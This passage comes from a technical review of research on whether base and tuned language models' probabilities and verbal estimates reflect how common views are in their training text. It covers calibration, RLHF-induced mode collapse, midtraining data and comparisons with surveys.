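*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tests models on questions where the right response is a distribution rather than a single answer. In one prompt, Tommy blindly takes a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The probability of "red" should be about 50%, but GPT-4o, a tuned model, gave it 99.7%.

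Lovering and colleagues' main results concern tuned models, which did worse than a simple rule that gives 70% to whichever colour has more marbles. The eight base models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours, so the paper reports these models' calibration scores only in an appendix. A readout would divide each colour's probability by the total for both, as in the knuckle example, but the team chose not to.

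Base models did better on a different task, continuing a sentence about sampling a whole number uniformly from a short interval. They put 82% to 96% of their probability on valid numbers. The most likely number got 28% on average, not far from the ideal of 23%. In tuned models it got 66%. This suggests that the extreme confidence in the marble example may come largely from tuning.

Lovering and colleagues also report that the base models' errors on the marble problems were larger when one of the two numbers was much more frequent than the other in Dolma, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.71. The frequency of a number in text might distort the model's probabilities, but the sizes of the numbers could also explain the correlation. Small numbers tend to be more common, so a large gap in frequency often goes with a large gap in size, as with 2 marbles against 9. A base model that stayed near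 an even split would make its largest errors on those problems even if frequency had no effect. A tuned model that always picked the larger number would make its smallest errors there, and the correlation was negative for several tuned models.

The experiment measures how closely the model's probabilities match the odds in the story. Authors don't choose the colour of a fictional marble by drawing lots, and they may prefer the unlikely colour because it makes a better story. In Wagner and Abend's terms, the test compares a completion distribution with an event distribution. If a model fails the test, that is a reason not to read its probabilities as odds, but it doesn't show that they misrepresent the text.

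### Population statistics

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, compared models with real populations on 169 tasks drawn from ten American datasets, covering subjects such as health, income, drug use and crime. In a typical prompt, they asked a model whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with "yes" and "no" as lettered options. They averaged the letters' probabilities over different orders of the options and compared the result with the survey data.

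They measured the distance $D$ between two distributions by adding up the gaps between their probabilities for each answer, averaged over groups of people. For a yes-or-no question in the harder tasks, which combine two to five characteristics such as age and income, the score is

$$S = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{D(\text{model})}{\min\{D(\text{uniform}),\,D(\text{all or nothing})\}},\ 0\right)$$

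"All or nothing" means giving 100% to the answer that is more common in the whole population. The best average score was 22 out of 100 on the simpler tasks and 17 on the harder ones. These results are for tuned models, but the base versions did no better overall on the harder tasks.

The scoring is strict for rare conditions. If 10% of a group has diabetes, the all-or-nothing rule gives 0% and has a distance of 0.2. A model that gives 15% scores 50, and one that gives 20% scores 0, although it is off by only 10 percentage points. But the models also do poorly by a more natural comparison. On 63 of the harder tasks, giving every group the population's overall rate would score 46, which would leave little credit for what the models knew about differences between groups.

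These scores don't measure textual prevalence either. Few 16-year-olds write about not having used marijuana, so a model could match its training text perfectly and still mispredict the survey results. The study does provide evidence against using answer probabilities in place of a survey.

Plečko and colleagues also tested more directly whether models learn frequencies from text. They drew people at random from two of the surveys, had another model write a short story about each one, and fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on 2,500 stories per survey. One story describes Ethan, a 22-year-old who has never tried marijuana, cocaine or heroin. The stories reflected the true frequencies, apart from sampling error, but the probabilities the models gave the answer letters didn't improve consistently, and on some tasks they got worse.

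This apparent failure of frequency matching may come from the test format. The models were trained on stories but tested with lettered questions, so they may have learned how often such stories mention marijuana use without applying it to the questions. The study didn't ask them to continue an unfinished story about a 22-year-old, which would have been the natural way to measure what they had learned. Dividing 2,500 people by age, race and education also leaves very few in some groups. The result is good evidence that frequencies learned from one kind of text don't automatically carry over to another kind of prompt.

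### What would count as evidence about text

Good calibration on quizzes shows that a base model's probabilities aren't arbitrary, but it can't show that a view with a readout of 70% appears in 70% of the text.

A direct test would use passages from the same source as the training text that the model had not been trained on. For each of many disputed claims, researchers would collect passages that take a side, cut each one off just before it does so, and record the probability the model gives to each view, as a share of the total for the competing views. They would then compare the average for each claim with the share of passages that assert it:

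$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q(\text{view} \mid \text{opening}_i) \quad\text{against}\quad \frac{\text{passages asserting the view}}{n}$$

Comparing claim by claim matters because a model that gave 70% to two myths with prevalences of 90% and 50% would pass a test that pooled them, despite being 20 points off on each. If the true share is 70%, the share measured from 50 passages per claim has a standard error of about 6 points, which falls to about 2 points with 500 passages.

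Real openings would also give each type of source the right weight in the average. If 80% of the relevant passages come from forums, about 80% of the openings will too, so no one has to estimate the weights. When the training text isn't public, a researcher could take openings from a similar public corpus, but the readout would depend on how similar the two corpora are on that subject.

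## What instruction tuning and RLHF change

Instruction tuning and RLHF usually make a model's answers more accurate and less varied, and both changes distort estimates of how common a view is in the training text. A tuned model may exaggerate the lead of the most common answer, or it may favour a minority answer.

### How a reward changes the odds

In RLHF, developers adjust the language model to earn high scores, or rewards, from a reward model that predicts people's ratings. They add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the language model as it stood before this stage. For a prompt $x$, the adjusted model $\pi$ should maximise

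$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adjusted model and the reference model.

The best possible $\pi$ has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

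where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to maximise then equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Nothing the model does can change $Z(x)$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, aims at an optimum of the same form.

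For two competing answers, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}, \qquad \Delta = r(A) - r(B)$$

If both answers earn the same reward, RLHF doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. In theory, then, it wouldn't change a readout if raters were indifferent between the competing views.

Raters usually care whether an answer is true. Suppose that a base model gives a myth 80% and the correct answer 20%, and that the correct answer's reward is higher by $2\beta$. Tuning lowers the myth's odds from 4 to $4 \times e^{-2} = 0.54$, so its share falls to 35%. Someone who used the tuned model to estimate prevalence would conclude that most of the text rejects the myth.

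Narrow majorities are the easiest to overturn. The order reverses when the reward difference divided by $\beta$ exceeds the logarithm of the original odds, which is 1.39 for an 80% majority and 0.20 for a 55% majority. A small $\beta$ makes reversals more likely, and some developers remove the penalty that $\beta$ controls. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) when training models on mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

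### Why familiar answers gain

Raters may also prefer familiar text when two responses are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. Leaving out a noise term, they model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $u(x,y)$ is the response's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives

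$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{u(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$. Any positive bias makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which exaggerates differences that were already there. If two equally useful answers start at 60% and 40%, they end up at 77% and 23% when $\gamma$ is 3, and at 92% and 8% when it is 6. The more common answer stays ahead, but the size of its lead no longer reflects the text. When this concentrates a model's output on one or a few answers where its earlier distribution was wider, researchers call it mode collapse.

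To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the response that was more probable under a base model, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

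This is good evidence that the bias exists, but we can't infer from it how large $\gamma$ is in any real model. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula requires the total for the whole response, and $\beta$ varies between developers. More probable text may also be clearer, in which case some of the apparent bias would be a reasonable preference.

The exponent applies to each response separately, so a view with several wordings can lose its lead even if raters have no preference between the views. In the earlier example, view A had one wording at 0.30 and view B had five at 0.08 each, which gave A 43% of the total. With $\gamma = 3$, A's weight is $0.30^3 = 0.027$ and B's is $5 \times 0.08^3 = 0.0026$, so A's share rises to 91%. A myth with a stock phrase could similarly gain share over a correction that people word differently each time.

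For two answers with one wording each, a single equation covers both effects. If A's share is $p$ in the base model and $p'$ in the tuned one, and $\Delta$ is now the difference in real usefulness, then

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \gamma\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

A researcher who sees only $p'$ can't recover $p$. A tuned readout of 77% could come from a base share of 60% with $\gamma = 3$ and no difference in usefulness, or from a base share of 31% with $\gamma = 1$ and $\Delta/\beta = 2$. Testing the model on questions with known prevalence wouldn't solve this, because $\Delta$ differs from question to question.

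### Instruction tuning has its own target

Instruction tuning uses no reward and usually minimises the same loss as pretraining. The argument for frequency matching therefore still applies, but the ideal model now matches the frequencies in the example responses that developers chose. If those responses correct every health myth they mention, the model should learn to correct the knuckle-cracking myth too, however often it appears in the pretraining text.

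In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) argue that models inherit a narrow range of content from their tuning data along with the desired style. They had base and tuned models write stories, then used another model to label features such as each story's location and the main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but among tuned models variety generally fell with size. The models they trained themselves wrote less varied stories when they fitted the tuning data more closely or had more tuning examples.

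Narrowing isn't inevitable, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. This probability is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ for a 60–40 split and 0.85, or 1.6 times as high, for a 92–8 split. The paper compares four instruction-tuned models' answers with people's answers to three large social surveys. For three of the models, the median ratio of the model's probability to people's was between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough further training on real survey responses, the median ratio was close to 1 for all four.

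This kind of training can widen or narrow a distribution, depending on the data. That doesn't help with a readout, because the researcher would need a sample from the distribution they were trying to measure. A ratio of 1 also doesn't guarantee that the right answers are common, since two draws from a 60–40 split are as likely to match as two draws from a 40–60 split.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of diversity through the tuning stages of Olmo 3. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The "Think" version was trained on the written reasoning of two other models, and the "Instruct" version on a broader set of responses. A third group of models was trained only with reinforcement learning, applied directly to the base model. The table gives each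 stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The same method had very different effects with different data. Reinforcement learning alone did little damage, but its rewards were mostly for tasks such as mathematics, code and following instructions, which do little to push a model toward one side of a dispute. Rewards based on people's preferences could do much more damage.

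The Think version lost the most diversity on the tasks closest to a readout, with falls of 79% on TruthfulQA and 78% on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested questions of value. These falls don't show how much a minority view's share fell, because two responses can be similar in wording and subject while taking opposite sides. According to a separate classifier, the Think version's answers on PRISM still tended to contradict one another, while the Instruct version's did so less.

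Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers, which developers are glad to remove. But removing them distorts estimates of how common a popular myth is in text, because the myth is itself a wrong answer.

### Base and tuned models compared

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares the base and tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on exam questions with lettered answers. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but also raised the expected calibration error by 13.1 points, from about 6 to 19. The error rose by 2 points for the largest Llama model and by 32 for the smallest Gemma model.

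This pattern fits the equation for tuned odds. A reward for correct answers would raise accuracy, and an exponent above 1 would make the model overconfident. The test measures calibration to correct answers, not to how often answers appear in text, but a model that assigns 95% probability to answers that are right 75% of the time has probably also lost the proportions it learned from its corpus.

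Those figures come from tuned models given the same plain prompt as the base models, so prompting a tuned model with ordinary text doesn't undo the tuning. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate user and assistant turns in a conversation, raised the error by another 2.7 points. In one test, the models also gave an answer a probability of being true that was 16 points higher, on average, when the template presented it as the assistant's reply than when it presented it as the user's message.

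Instruction tuning can make a model overconfident even without training on human preferences. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that it worsened calibration on exam questions in several model families. The paper suggests that tuning makes a model's internal features less diverse. Its remedy, label smoothing, trains the model to give slightly less than 100% probability to each token in the example response and to spread the rest evenly over the vocabulary. This reduced calibration error, though much less in small Llama 3 models. It wouldn't recover an estimate of a view's prevalence, because it moves probabilities towards an even split rather than back towards each view's share of the text.

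In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave models a target distribution, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and asked 200 times for a single draw. They measured the total variation distance between the answers and the target, where 0 is a perfect match. The base models averaged about 0.2 over five targets. The tuned versions' distances were greater by 0.15 for Llama 3.1, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen2.5. The tuned Mistral model had instruction tuning but no RLHF.

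Several further tests point to tuning as the cause. In OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the distance grew at every tuning stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 after the last stage. A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions of extra tokens of code-focused pretraining but no instruction tuning did no worse than the original base model. Jang and colleagues also applied varying fractions of the weight changes from tuning to two models, and the larger the fraction, the further the answers were from the target.

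Raising the temperature is unlikely to undo tuning's effect on answer probabilities. In GPT-4o, the log-probabilities of the two leading answers differed by between 3.75 and more than 16, depending on the target. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2. Even without that limit, a single temperature couldn't correct gaps of such different sizes, and if tuning has reversed the order of two single-token answers, no positive temperature can restore it.

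These experiments test whether a model can follow an instruction to be random, not whether it reproduces the proportions in its training text. All three base models came close to an even split over five options but failed on both uneven five-option targets. The results are still relevant because estimating prevalence from sampled answers requires a model that gives different answers on different draws.

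Jang and colleagues found that the tuned model GPT-4o could describe a distribution much better than it could sample from one. Its sampled answers were 0.52 from the target on average, while its written descriptions were within 0.03. The prompt had already stated the target, which makes the second figure less impressive. The gap was smaller on 100 American opinion questions for which the prompt gave no target. A described distribution was 0.22 from the survey results, compared with 0.46 for answers sampled from simulated respondents.

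### Whose opinions the tuned models favoured

Tuning that concentrates a model's answers also affects which opinions they match. Santurkar et al. (2023) found that OpenAI's tuned models were relatively closer than its base models to the opinions of liberal, wealthy, well-educated and less religious Americans. These groups resemble the workers who rated responses for an earlier OpenAI model, although the company hasn't published who rated responses for the models in the study. The study also tested a tuned model from AI21 Labs, and its opinions remained similar to those of base models, so tuning doesn't always cause this shift.

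The tuned model text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals only in relative terms. It matched both liberals and very conservative people less well than the base model davinci did, but the fall was much larger for very conservative people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score fell from 0.774 to 0.721 for liberals and from 0.772 to 0.661 for very conservative people.

The model's match with liberals fell because it had come to give one option more than 99% of the probability in most cases, whereas liberals disagree among themselves. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. When Santurkar and colleagues compared it with each group's most common opinions instead of the full range, it matched liberals and moderates well. A person who asked only for its top answer might therefore conclude that it represented Democrats accurately.

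The change from the base models is harder to interpret, partly because the base models' near-uniform answers could explain which groups they resembled. The two OpenAI models may also have come from different base models, so this comparison is less controlled than the later ones between matched pairs.

### How a political lean can survive

Despite the evidence so far, a tuned model's answers may still reflect its training text. Ceron and colleagues compared models' political stances with those of their training corpora. They found that Olmo 3's stances pointed the same way at every training stage and that tuning changed only their strength.

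This is compatible with mode collapse. An exponent above 1 increases the more common answer's lead without changing which answer leads, and this has little effect on the correlation. Suppose four views have base shares of 70%, 60%, 40% and 30%. With $\gamma = 3$ and no difference in reward, the tuned shares are 93%, 77%, 23% and 7%. The correlation between the two sets is above 0.99, but the tuned shares differ from the base shares by an average of 20 percentage points.

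Olmo 3's tuning data also leaned left, like its pretraining text. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 in the instruction-tuning data and 4.5 to 1 in the DPO data. In the pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined, the ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. The instruction-tuning data took a significantly stronger stance than those corpora on five of the eight issues. In the equation, the base odds and the effect of tuning favored the same side, so tuning would not have reversed the order.

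The finding may not hold for other models. Olmo 3 was the only family for which Ceron and colleagues had the data from every stage, and a developer could choose tuning data that favored the other side. Ceron and colleagues also averaged many statements into each issue, which could hide reversals on single statements. A tuned model's political answers may therefore be weak evidence of which side of a broad issue has more text, but they can't distinguish a 55% majority from a 95% one.

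Developers want models to give correct answers, so on questions about popular myths, tuning usually pushes a model away from the answer most common in the text. A tuned model is therefore least reliable as a guide to prevalence on these questions, which are the ones that would test whether a method finds the true answer or the popular one.

### Base models that have seen instructions

Using a base model avoids these problems only if the model has had no such training, but many models that developers call base models have had some.

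Developers add instructions and model-written text late in pretraining because it works. *Olmo 3* states that its developers included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining to prepare the model for later tuning. Reasoning traces made up about 8% of the midtraining data, and ordinary web pages only about 27%. The instruction data was only around 0.1% of the model's total training text, but late text can influence a model disproportionately, as the experiments with documents about AI behaviour suggested.

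The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a family of small language models, describes a controlled test of instruction data in which the developers finished training the same partly trained model in two ways. One run used only natural text, with a higher share of books, papers and encyclopaedias, and the other added 7% instruction data. The added data raised the score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 43.8% to 51.2%, and on a set of hard school science questions from 42.8% to 59.6%. Scores also rose sharply during the run without instruction data.

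Neither run is ideal for a readout, because instruction data teaches the model to treat a question as a request for the right answer, and extra encyclopaedias give formal sources more weight. In the earlier forum example, a neutral prompt gave forum posts a weight of 80% and reference works 20%, for a readout of 58%. If late training changed those weights to 50% each, the same prompt would give a readout of 40%. The developers released models of both kinds, so a researcher could run the same prompts on each to measure how much instruction data affects readouts.

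Model-written text raises a different problem. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes such text as a standard part of training and cites one dataset for which developers rephrased two trillion tokens. The paper's own dataset has 486 billion tokens of web text that a tuned model rewrote as tables, tutorials, mathematics problems and FAQs.

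Rewriting training text with a tuned model can change how common a view is, because the model may correct errors. Suppose 60 of 100 web pages assert a myth, and a tuned model rewrites all 100, correcting the myth in 15 of them. The myth is then asserted in 45 of the rewritten pages. If a model is trained on both sets, the prevalence in its training text is 52.5%. A readout of 52.5% would match that text but underestimate the 60% prevalence in what people wrote.

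Documents added late in training may also affect some subjects and not others. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model, after its ordinary pretraining, on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AI systems behaved well in one version and badly in another. This shifted the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios in the expected direction. The two versions mostly behaved alike on tests less similar to the scenarios, all run after further training in reasoning. A base model could therefore pass a check on one subject and still give a distorted estimate on another that its late training covered.

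When developers don't disclose the late training data, a researcher can look for signs of it. Liu and colleagues gave models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding instructions, and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time, which led the team to suspect that the training data included questions joined to their answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and the team called it a nearly pure base model.

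The same test is easy to run on the subject of a readout. After "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?", a model trained on ordinary text should sometimes continue with another question, a forum user's story or the rest of an article. If nearly every sample is a tidy answer, the model was probably trained on a lot of instruction data. Frequent chat replies or quizzes with answers in samples from an empty prompt suggest the same thing. Neither test can rule out instruction data, because rewritten web pages can look like ordinary articles and a model may produce instruction-style text only after certain prompts.

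If the developers have released a checkpoint from before midtraining, the best test is to run the same readout on it and on the final base model. Similar results would suggest that the midtraining text had little effect on that question. If the results differ, the earlier checkpoint better reflects the main corpus, though it may have learned less about subjects that few documents discuss.

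## Asking a tuned model how common a view is

Many of the strongest models are available only in tuned form, often without token probabilities. A researcher can still ask such a model for an estimate in words, with a question such as "Of the web pages that take a side on whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, what percentage assert that it does?" A reply that gives a percentage for each answer is called a verbalised distribution.

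Asking a tuned model for a distribution takes far fewer queries than sampling. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), asking Llama 3.3 70B once for a distribution of flight destinations produced 35 destinations, while asking it 300 times for a single destination produced only two different ones. This shows how much variety a verbal answer can recover from a tuned model, but not whether the percentages are right.

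### Where the percentage comes from

The probability a base model gives "arthritis" comes from training on passages that continue in various ways. When a tuned model replies "70%", that figure is also predicted text. It may reflect a poll, an article that calls the belief common, or some general trace left by training on the passages themselves.

These sources can lead to conflicting estimates. A page that begins "Contrary to popular belief" rejects a myth but also states that it is popular. If thousands of websites publish such corrections, the myth's share of the text falls, but the tuned model's estimate of how common the myth is could rise.

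*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compared models' answers to questions about language with direct measurements of their probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they compared the log-probabilities that 21 open models gave each sentence, then asked the models which sentence was better. Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but they agreed only weakly (Cohen's kappa of about 0.25). A model's answers also predicted its own log-probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model trained from a different random start.

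*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that failing to find such self-knowledge doesn't prove it is absent. It suggests that the two methods complement each other because they test different abilities. Either way, a researcher shouldn't treat a stated percentage as a report of the model's log-probabilities.

### The state-name experiment

Zhang and colleagues, who also identified the typicality bias described earlier, provide the most direct comparison between stated percentages and training text. In their method, verbalised sampling, the user asks a tuned model for several answers and a probability for each. They argue that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request. It would therefore answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but a request for a distribution of jokes with a distribution that may resemble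 the one it learned in pretraining.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to name US states with a probability for each, and averaged the probabilities over ten trials. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare these averages with each state's share of the state-name mentions in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. The divergence is zero for a perfect match and grows quickly when the model gives a very low probability to a state that appears often in the corpus.

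When asked for probabilities, Claude had a divergence of 0.12 and GPT-4.1 had one of 0.13. When the models just listed the states, which treats all fifty as equally common, the divergence was 0.44, so asking for probabilities reduced it by about 70%. When Zhang and colleagues asked 500 times for a single state, the models kept repeating a few, such as California and Texas, and the divergence was about 15 or 16. Those last figures mean little in themselves, because the divergence is infinite if any state is missing, and they depend on the small number that replaced each zero.

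A divergence of 0.12 is good for fifty options, but it would be poor for two. If 75% of passages assert a myth and the model says 50%, the divergence is

$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.5} + 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.5} = 0.13$$

There are other reasons not to extend the result to disputed views. The corpus figures are counts of name mentions, and a sentence about the weather in Texas mentions the state without expressing a view. A search for "Washington" also finds the capital and the president. Populous states tend to be mentioned more, so a model could have done well using population alone. RedPajama is also only a stand-in for the two models' training text, which their developers have not published.

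Zhang and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They also tested 40 questions of the same kind, but ignored the stated probabilities and counted how often each answer appeared among 100 responses. The average divergence was 14.4 for single requests, 4.3 for plain lists and 3.5 for lists with probabilities. So the evidence that the stated percentages match how often answers appear in text comes from one question.

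The wording of the request may also affect the percentages a model gives. Zhang and colleagues tried seven definitions of "probability", including how likely a response is and how typical it is. They compared the definitions on a poetry task, so their results can't show which one gives percentages closest to how common a view is in the text.

Small models may fail at the task altogether. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tested the published prompt on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 100 target distributions. For 46 of the targets, every probability in the model's list was zero, and for another 14 the list contained only invalid outcomes.

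### Ratings of words and statements

Words are easier to count than views, so they are a simpler test. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* examined GPT-J, a base model trained on the Pile. Across 19,320 English words, frequency explained 75% of the variation in the model's log-probabilities but only 37% of that in how familiar people found the words.

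A model's verbal ratings seem to match people's ratings more closely than they match frequency in text. *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* reports a GPT model's ratings of how familiar German words are, on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the words' frequency in subtitles, blogs, tweets and newspapers. On another set of 2,010 words, which included many whose familiarity ratings and frequencies disagreed, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with people's, compared with 0.62 for word frequency.

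This shows that a model's verbal rating can follow people's impressions more closely than it follows text, though the model wasn't wrong to do so, since it had been asked about familiarity. In an older study, students rated how *often* words occur, and the counts predicted their ratings better than the model did (0.68 against 0.55). A researcher who wants textual prevalence should therefore ask about passages, not about what is familiar or widely believed.

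The largest errors were on taboo words. People gave "Hakenkreuz" (swastika) an average familiarity rating of 6.35, while the model gave it 1.02. This may be because tuning discourages offensive language, in which case a tuned model could also greatly understate how common an offensive opinion is.

van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, asked for ratings of whole statements. They began with climate claims that fact-checkers had found false, and kept those that a model also labelled false. They then reworded each claim in six uncertain ways, for instance by adding "It is believed that". After rewording, the three models they tested no longer labelled about a quarter of the statements false.

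They also asked each model to rate from 1 to 100 "how frequently people make a statement of this type". With each extra point, the odds that a statement was not labeled "false" rose by 7.1% for GPT-4o, 4.9% for DeepSeek-V2 and 2.5% for Llama 3. Over ten points, the odds roughly double for GPT-4o and rise by 28% for Llama 3. But the ratings explained little of the labeling. On a measure where 1 is a perfect fit, the result was 0.195 for GPT-4o and below 0.04 for the other two.

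So the ratings aren't pure noise, but we can't tell from the study whether they are accurate, because the researchers had no counts to compare them with. They note that the correct frequencies can't be known. The prompt is also about what people say rather than what is claimed in text, and "a statement of this type" could mean this claim, any climate claim or any hedged remark. Nor can a rating of 60 be read as a share, since two opposite claims could both get 60.

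The correlation has several possible explanations. A model might be more lenient towards statements that seem common, or it might rate a statement as common because it seems true. The wording could also affect both judgments. Phrases like "It is believed that" removed the "false" label about half the time, perhaps because it is true that some people believe the claim. Such phrases may also make a statement sound like something people often say. If apparent truth raises the commonness ratings, they will understate how common popular myths are.

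### Comparisons with surveys

Most tests of verbalised distributions use opinion surveys. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of getting a distribution from a model on 92 questions about science, politics and values. Each distribution was scored from 0 to 100 by its closeness to the survey results, with a smaller penalty for misplacing probability on a neighbouring answer than on a distant one.

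Averaged over five leading models, sampling five answers to the same question scored 64.0, and sampling one answer to each of five paraphrases scored 64.1. Asking the models to state the distribution in words scored 80.1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first two methods, because five answers can only give shares in steps of 20 percentage points.

They tested log-probabilities separately, on four Llama models. For the two 70-billion-parameter models, log-probabilities averaged 66.5 over the three surveys, and verbal estimates averaged 79.5. For the 11-billion-parameter model, log-probabilities averaged 80.5 and verbal estimates 74.0. The verbal method therefore seems to need a capable model.

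Kambhatla and colleagues then corrected the distributions with a regression trained on labelled data. They used it to convert the share a model gave an option into the share survey respondents gave it, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. After this correction, the three main methods scored almost the same on new questions (84.6, 84.6 and 85.1). One to ten labelled examples were usually enough.

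The correction may have worked partly by discarding the models' estimates, so the results don't establish that the choice of method hardly matters once a few answers are known. If a model's shares carried no information, the best regression would predict the same value for every option, and rescaling would make that an even split. On the World Values Survey, nine of the fifteen corrected scores were exactly 80.3, across four models and all three methods. That is hard to explain unless the corrected distributions were often the same. In a readout, such a correction would pull a 90% majority towards 50%.

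Grief-Albert and colleagues, whose interview experiment was described earlier, also asked both base and tuned models to predict the survey results directly. The table shows the average total variation distance from the survey, where lower is better and an even split scores 0.271.

| Model | Base, sampled | Base, asked for percentages | Tuned, asked for percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
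| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger tuned model, scored 0.142. So for all but the smallest pair, Grief-Albert and colleagues got closer to public opinion by asking a tuned model than by sampling a base model. Similarly, *SimBench* found that verbalised distributions consistently beat token probabilities for tuned models, and *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models describe human responses more accurately than they simulate them. But Centaur-70B, a model trained on behavioural data, ranked second in *BehaviorBench* at simulating responses and last at describing them.

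None of this shows that verbal estimates accurately measure how common a view is in text. The surveys measure what people think, and a model trained on many polls may predict a new one well without having learned how often each opinion appears in text. Where text and public opinion differ, estimates become less accurate as measures of textual prevalence the more closely they match the survey.

### Substitute or cross-check

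A researcher who only needs to know roughly which views are common and which are rare can reasonably ask a strong tuned model instead of using a base model. The subject should be one where there is no obvious reason to expect the model's answer to be biased, such as which of several harmless hobbies websites discuss most. Even then, the researcher should first try the same question on subjects with known counts, including at least one where the most common view is false.

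Asking a tuned model how common a view is should serve only as a cross-check when the exact share matters, or when the view is false or offensive. It therefore can't be the main measure in a test of whether a label-free method finds what is true or what is popular, because that test depends on popular falsehoods.

Suppose a base model's readout for the knuckle myth is 75% and a tuned model's estimate is 40%. The gap doesn't show which figure is wrong. The tuned model may have estimated how many people believe the myth, or lowered its estimate because the myth is false. The base model's prompt may also have resembled a forum post, when most of the relevant text is in health leaflets.

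Some of these explanations are easy to test:

- Ask the tuned model separately what share of passages assert the myth, what share of people believe it and how likely it is to be true. If it gives about 40% each time, it probably isn't distinguishing between them.
- Repeat the base readout with prompts in several styles. If it ranges from 30% to 80%, the source mixture could account for the whole gap.
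- If the two models belong to one open family, ask the base model for a percentage too. An answer near 40% would suggest that the gap comes from asking in words, while one near 75% would point to tuning.

With a closed model, the researcher has to use a base model from another developer, so a gap could also reflect different training text.

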